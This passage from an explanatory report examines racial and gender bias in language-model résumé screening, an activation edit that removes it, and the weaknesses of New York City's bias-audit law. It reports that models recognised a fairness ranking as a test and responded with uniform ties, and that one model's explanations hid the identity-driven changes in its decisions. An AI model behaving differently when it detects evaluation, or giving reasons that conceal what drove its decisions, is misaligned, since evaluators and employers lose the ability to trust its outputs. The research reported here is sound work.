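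| Model | Simple test | With details about Meta | With details about Meta and the internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | Not tested |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

In the realistic test, Mistral chose 34% of White candidates and 46% of Black ones. That impact ratio of 0.75 is below the 0.8 minimum set by the four-fifths rule. Most models also favoured women, usually by a smaller margin. The gaps persisted when Karvonen and Marks removed the passages about diversity from Meta's description.

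No instruction was reliably the best. With the legal warning, Mistral's gap was 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 with the other three instructions. But Gemini's gap with the same warning was 11 points, twice as large as with the instruction about hidden assumptions. The published results include no test without an instruction, so they do not show how much any of the four helped.

The simple test may also have hidden some bias. In that test, the four models with public weights accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, which leaves little room for a gap. High acceptance rates cannot be the full explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 82% of candidates in both one simple test and one realistic test, but its gap was 1.4 points in the simple test and 7.5 points in the realistic one.

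When Karvonen and Marks asked three commercial models for brief reasoning before the decision, the gaps were smaller, between 0 and 4 points. When they also told the models to accept only exceptional candidates, the gaps were 5 to 8 points. The reasoning did not help reveal the bias. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent identity changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or sex.

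### Editing the model's internal calculations

Karvonen and Marks tried an alternative that changes the model's calculations while it reads a résumé. At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. They fed the model artificial texts about people of different races and averaged these lists for each group. The difference between the two averages gave a direction associated with race, and they found one for gender in the same way.

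Let v be the model's list of numbers at some point in a résumé, u the direction (scaled to length 1) and b the midpoint between the two groups along it. For a single direction, the edit is:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

After the edit, v′ · u equals b for every candidate, so the model can no longer distinguish them along that direction.

The edit nearly eliminated the average racial gap (last column of the table). It also worked when the researchers replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network. Mistral had favoured members from historically Black colleges by 7.6 points, and after the edit it favoured members from other colleges by about one point.

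The method was somewhat less consistent than the averages suggest. With one of the four instructions, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points. In the realistic test, the edit closed this model's racial gap but also raised its acceptance rates, from 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates to 67% of both. An employer would need to check whether the extra candidates were good ones. The model's score on a general knowledge test also fell by 3.7 points, while the other models lost about one point or less.

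The edit requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a team that uses an ordinary interface can't apply it. The model's developer could offer the edit as an option.

### Are newer models fairer?

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reused the résumés from Karvonen and Marks to test seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. It found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favour of women and Black candidates, which the models' reasoning mostly did not mention. In other tests, the reasoning cited race or gender often enough that the researchers excluded the result, so explanations sometimes reveal bias. However, these models all date from 2025.

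Two studies include models from 2026. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, each on about 24,000 pairs of profiles matched to real job advertisements. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

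In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant gap after they corrected for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White candidates was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of less than half a point.

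These results are encouraging, but both studies used short prompts. The 2025 models that Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair with short prompts, so the newer results do not show what would happen with a long description of the employer and a demand for exceptional candidates. None of the three later studies tested that combination on a 2026 model.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that a fairness test can be too obvious. When they asked models to rank four copies of one application under different names, the models always ranked them as tied. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also tied copies that differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove a hidden preference, but a test that always produces ties cannot reveal one either. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications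 of varying quality, a task the models rarely described as a fairness test. In those rankings, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any difference in race they measured.

### What do makers and outsiders test?

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what makers publish about their models with what others publish about them. It covers 186 reports that makers issued with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scores each from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little detail about the method, and 3 a detailed account.

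Makers' release reports scored 0.77 on average, while outsiders' evaluations scored 2.64. This gap exaggerates the difference in how carefully the two groups work. The researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for work on these topics, so a source with nothing to report would rarely have entered the sample. But they gave a maker's report a 0 for every topic it left out.

Of the 186 release reports, 125 contained no bias evaluation. The published scores imply that the other 61 averaged about 2.1, so the main problem is missing evaluations rather than vague ones. The scores measure only how much detail a report gives, and a detailed report can describe a poor test. Model makers may also run tests that they do not publish.

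Among the leading makers, Google's release reports averaged 2.0 for bias, OpenAI's 1.5, Anthropic's 1.2 and xAI's 0. The research team also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that their company played it down because of the political climate. Another said that companies tend to worry more about toxic output because it is a more obvious threat to their reputation.

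System cards, the reports that makers publish about a model's abilities and risks, can use "bias" to mean something that has little to do with selection rates. A system card from Anthropic lists political even-handedness, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering and election integrity under bias and integrity. The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about short scenes. For example, a model might be given a scene with an older and a younger person in a phone shop and have to choose which one was confused. If the scene contains no evidence either way, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the older person is relying on a stereotype.

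Fortune (2025) reported political even-handedness scores of 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for GPT-5. It also reported that Anthropic had put guidelines on political neutrality in Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Makers therefore control bias with instructions as well as training.

These tests are reasonable for a chatbot that discusses politics or answers questions, but they do not resemble a decision about whom to interview. A model could answer every benchmark question correctly and still favour one group when it reads résumés, so an employer cannot use the scores to judge whether the model will stay within the employer's own fairness tolerance.

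### Should the maker or the user check?

In the survey of 1,000 large companies, 88% placed responsibility for the risks of generative AI on the model's maker. This view is reasonable because normally only the maker can correct the weights, and one correction can benefit thousands of customers. A small employer may also have too few applicants to measure a gap between groups reliably.

Widely shared models create a further risk that no single employer can see. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases across language models to differences in how often members of each group are rejected by every employer. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, about one in 1,000 people who apply to all ten will be rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same model in the same way for similar jobs, that share could rise to one in two. The model's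 maker could look for this pattern across its customers more easily than any one customer could.

The argument for checks by the user is that a model's behaviour depends on context. Karvonen and Marks changed a model's behaviour by adding an ordinary description of an employer, and a maker cannot test every description that its customers might write. Reuel and colleagues point out that makers often do not know enough about a particular use to evaluate it properly. The user knows the prompt, the cut-off and what staff do with the answer. It also chooses how large a gap to tolerate, so only the user can say whether a five-point gap is a failure.

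There is a stronger case for the user than for the maker to run the final outcome check. A maker can use tests to rule out a badly biased model, but not to show that a lender's or employer's decisions are within tolerance. Makers could help much more by publishing tests on realistic decisions and announcing model changes early enough for customers to repeat their own tests.

Many users can run a paired test. Suppose changing the name on a résumé changes the model's decision for 10% of résumés, in either direction. The employer needs about 960 résumés to measure the average effect with a margin of error of two points. It would need about 4,800 real applicants in each group to measure a gap in selection rates that precisely, if about half of applicants are selected. The employer should run the paired test with its full prompt and usual cut-off, and repeat it whenever it edits the prompt or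 the maker replaces the model. Measuring the selection rates of real applicants will take longer, but it is the only way to show whether the gap is within the tolerance.

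## Do laws that require bias audits lead to more evaluation?

New York City's Local Law 144 has led some employers to publish audits of their hiring tools, but researchers had found only 44 reports by November 2024. Nobody seems to have counted such audits before the law, so how much evaluation the law added is unknown. The audits check the tools' outcomes, and a published result does not show whether a tool has a fairness constraint or whether anyone tested that constraint.

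New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software.

### What New York's law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and its rules cover employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They apply if the job is at least partly in a New York City office, if it is a remote job attached to one, or if the employment agency is located in the city. They cover early screening as well as final decisions, but not searches for people who have not yet applied.

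The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it in the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. A vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it was done.

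The auditor must normally use data from real applicants, and may combine data from several employers. An employer can rely on a combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data. The city has not defined statistical significance or set standards for test data. It does not allow auditors to infer applicants' race or sex.

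The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool. It must also publish the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each category of sex, race and the two combined, as well as the number of people whose category is unknown. The law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

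### Working out an impact ratio

The city's rules give the example of a tool that screens résumés. It selects 215 of 412 White men and 7 of 17 women who are Native American or Alaska Native:

White men: 215/412 = 52.2%

Native American or Alaska Native women: 7/17 = 41.2%

Impact ratio: 41.2/52.2 = 0.789

The ratio compares the selection rate of these 17 women with that of white men, who have the highest rate of the 14 combinations of sex and race. It is the only one of the example's 23 ratios below 0.8, and selecting one more of the women would raise it to 0.90. Because the women make up less than 2% of the data, the auditor could leave the ratio out, but the published summary would then have to include a justification, the number of women and their selection rate.

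If a tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Employers often use a different cut-off, and a gap between groups can appear at one cut-off but not another, as it did for the lender whose two groups had the same average credit score but different spreads. An audit of those scores would show a ratio of 1.00 between the two groups' shares, but at the lender's higher cut-off the ratio was about 0.6.

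### Why a ratio does not show whether anyone checked a constraint

A tool can have a good impact ratio without any fairness constraint if the groups' applications happen to be similar. It can also have a good ratio while breaking a constraint that limits the gap between selection rates. For example, selection rates of 50% and 42% give a good ratio of 0.84 but break a five-point limit. If the developers chose equal opportunity as the constraint, the ratio is even less informative, because it ignores who was qualified.

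An auditor could ask for the tolerance and inspect the code, but does not have to. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can therefore meet the requirements with a table of applicants and selections.

When the data come from several employers, the ratio may not describe the employer that publishes it. A large gap between groups at one company could disappear when its results are combined with those of ten others.

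### What does a missing audit mean?

If an employer's website has no audit, an outsider usually can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The employer might not use an automated tool, or might have decided the law does not cover its tool. It might also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it has chosen not to publish.

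Two employers can use the same tool in almost the same way and have different legal duties. Suppose one gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and gives an interview and a work sample 30% each. The law applies because the score has the largest weight. If the other employer gives the score 40% and the interview 60%, the law does not apply, as long as that employer never uses the score alone or to overrule the interview.

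For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Participants who knew how the city had drafted the law said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a weaker definition of the tools it covers. Many auditors complained that the definition was too open to interpretation.

Employers have used this freedom. When Wright and colleagues contacted the employers in their study, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right, but nobody outside the companies could check which ones.

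### How many employers have published audits?

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for bias audits as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, Wright and colleagues recorded 18 with audit reports (5%) and 13 with notices telling applicants about a hiring tool (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

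These figures are not compliance rates, because no one knows how many employers the law covered. The sample may also not represent employers in general. The researchers drew it mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates and added employers they already knew had published audits, which would raise the percentage. On the other hand, the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

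Audits are also hard to find because the city has no central collection of them. Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* in September that searches and tips had found audit results from five companies. Wright and colleagues had already found 19 reports within a month of the law taking effect, 14 from employers and five from vendors.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough search, which took more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had audits that the search could find, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between these figures does not measure how many companies broke it.

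### How informative are the published audits?

Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one such ratio. Part of the difference arises because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits, which each contain many ratios. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance (nine in 386) of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, an audit with 23 ratios would have a 42% chance of containing at least one below 0.8.

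A low ratio can arise by chance even when a tool is unbiased. Suppose 100 people in each of seven racial categories apply, and the tool gives everyone the same 50% chance of selection. The standard error of each group's selection rate is five percentage points. The highest of the seven rates will typically be about 57% and the lowest about 43%, a ratio of 0.76. With 10,000 people in each category, the lowest ratio would typically be about 0.97. One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed objected to comparing groups this way, because the usual method is to choose the protected group before looking at the data.

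Good ratios can be misleading too. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they included. To show how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that each group could have. If s of a group's n known applicants were selected, and x applicants have no recorded category, the limits are:

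s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The city's example leaves out 250 people. The tool selected 75 of the 164 applicants recorded as Black women, an impact ratio of 0.88. If all 250 were also Black women, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.35, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.50, if it selected them all.

Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could actually be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the people with no recorded category are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed these people had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by publishing their selection rate, which the law does not require.

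Some audits contain almost no information about the tool. One auditor used a random number generator to produce test scores, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Three quarters of the reports used real data, 16% used test data, and the source was unclear in the rest. In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires employers to publish it.

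Auditors told Groves and colleagues how poor data can get into an audit. Some said that vendors resisted sharing data or that confidentiality agreements blocked access. Others said that people guessed race and sex from names despite the ban on inferring them. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about evenly split. An auditor also said it would be easy to select data that produced "stellar results", but denied doing so.

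Employers may also publish mainly good results. Wright and colleagues report that several audit providers said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The researchers suggest that lawyers may consider a possible city fine less risky than giving evidence to someone who might sue. If so, the legal risk discouraged publication but not testing. The researchers also know of one employer that removed a report with ratios below 0.8, but they could not establish why.

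### How has the city enforced the law?

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, summarises the state audit's findings for DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts the bias audits the law requires. The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's helpline, most failed to reach the responsible department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

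The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found little wrong. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, involving issues such as audit quality, the auditor's independence and the data. Neither review covered companies that had published nothing, which might have skipped the audit altogether.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to review audits more thoroughly and to monitor whether employers repeat them each year, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Relying on complaints does little to address null compliance, because job applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gives to a tool.

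### Laws that set other duties

Illinois has restricted AI in hiring without adopting New York's audit model. Amendments to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since January 1, 2026, require employers to give notice of AI use and prohibit its discriminatory use in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer might test its tools to avoid breaking the ban, but the public would not necessarily see the results.

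California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, give employers a more direct reason to test for bias. In a discrimination case, the regulations make it relevant whether the employer tested, how recent and thorough the testing was, and how the employer responded to the results. A lack of testing can count against the employer. This may encourage better tests than a fixed table of ratios would, but it may have little effect on employers that do not expect to be sued.

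The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools, to examine their data for possible biases and test the systems against measures and thresholds set in advance. Such testing is closer to evaluating a fairness constraint, because a threshold could set the allowed difference between groups. But the act does not specify a fairness measure, so a maker could choose to set thresholds only for other qualities, such as accuracy.

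Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users also had to assess each system's effects and review it for discrimination every year. Colorado postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026. New York's law has a longer public record than either.

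### Do mandates create evaluation or paperwork?

A before-and-after study would compare the number of hiring tools employers tested before July 2023 with the number they tested afterwards. Neither Wright and colleagues nor Gerchick and colleagues had a count from before the law. The growth from 19 known reports in August 2023 to 44 in November 2024 is not a substitute for this comparison, because the later total includes old reports and reflects a longer search.

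The closest measure of change is a comparison of the law's first two years by Gerchick and colleagues, who found 25 reports for 2023 but could match only 13 of them to a report for 2024. Some of the other 12 employers or vendors may have stopped using the tool, or published an audit that the researchers missed. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's, so they did not necessarily contain new evidence.

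Supporters of mandates can still point to some effects. Many of the 44 reports would probably not be public without the law. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had prompted clients to improve how they manage AI more generally, and one said that audit documents had helped staff feel entitled to a say in how their company uses AI. These auditors often sell such services, so they have a reason to emphasise the benefits. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for New York City jobs but still used them elsewhere. That may protect applicants from a biased tool, but it also means there is one fewer tool to evaluate.

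The weakest audits strongly support the argument that the law creates paperwork. A company that publishes ratios based on random scores meets a deadline but learns nothing about its applicants. Such an audit may be worse than none if it reassures people. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but Gerchick and colleagues could not find the number of applicants in each group in the public version of the audit.

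The law has probably led to some useful outcome checks, along with many uninformative ones. Better rules could increase the share that are useful. For example, a city could require every employer that uses a scoring tool to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it is exempt, so that a missing document would be a clear violation. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place.

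Wright and colleagues also suggest a legal minimum for impact ratios, which would give testers the pass mark that many teams lack. But employers with poor results would then have even more reason to claim an exemption. A strict minimum would also fail many fair tools that had few applicants in some categories, unless the rules allowed for the margin of error.

These changes alone would not show whether a model meets its developer's own fairness constraint. The published summary would also need to state the fairness measure and tolerance the developers chose, and compare the result with that tolerance.
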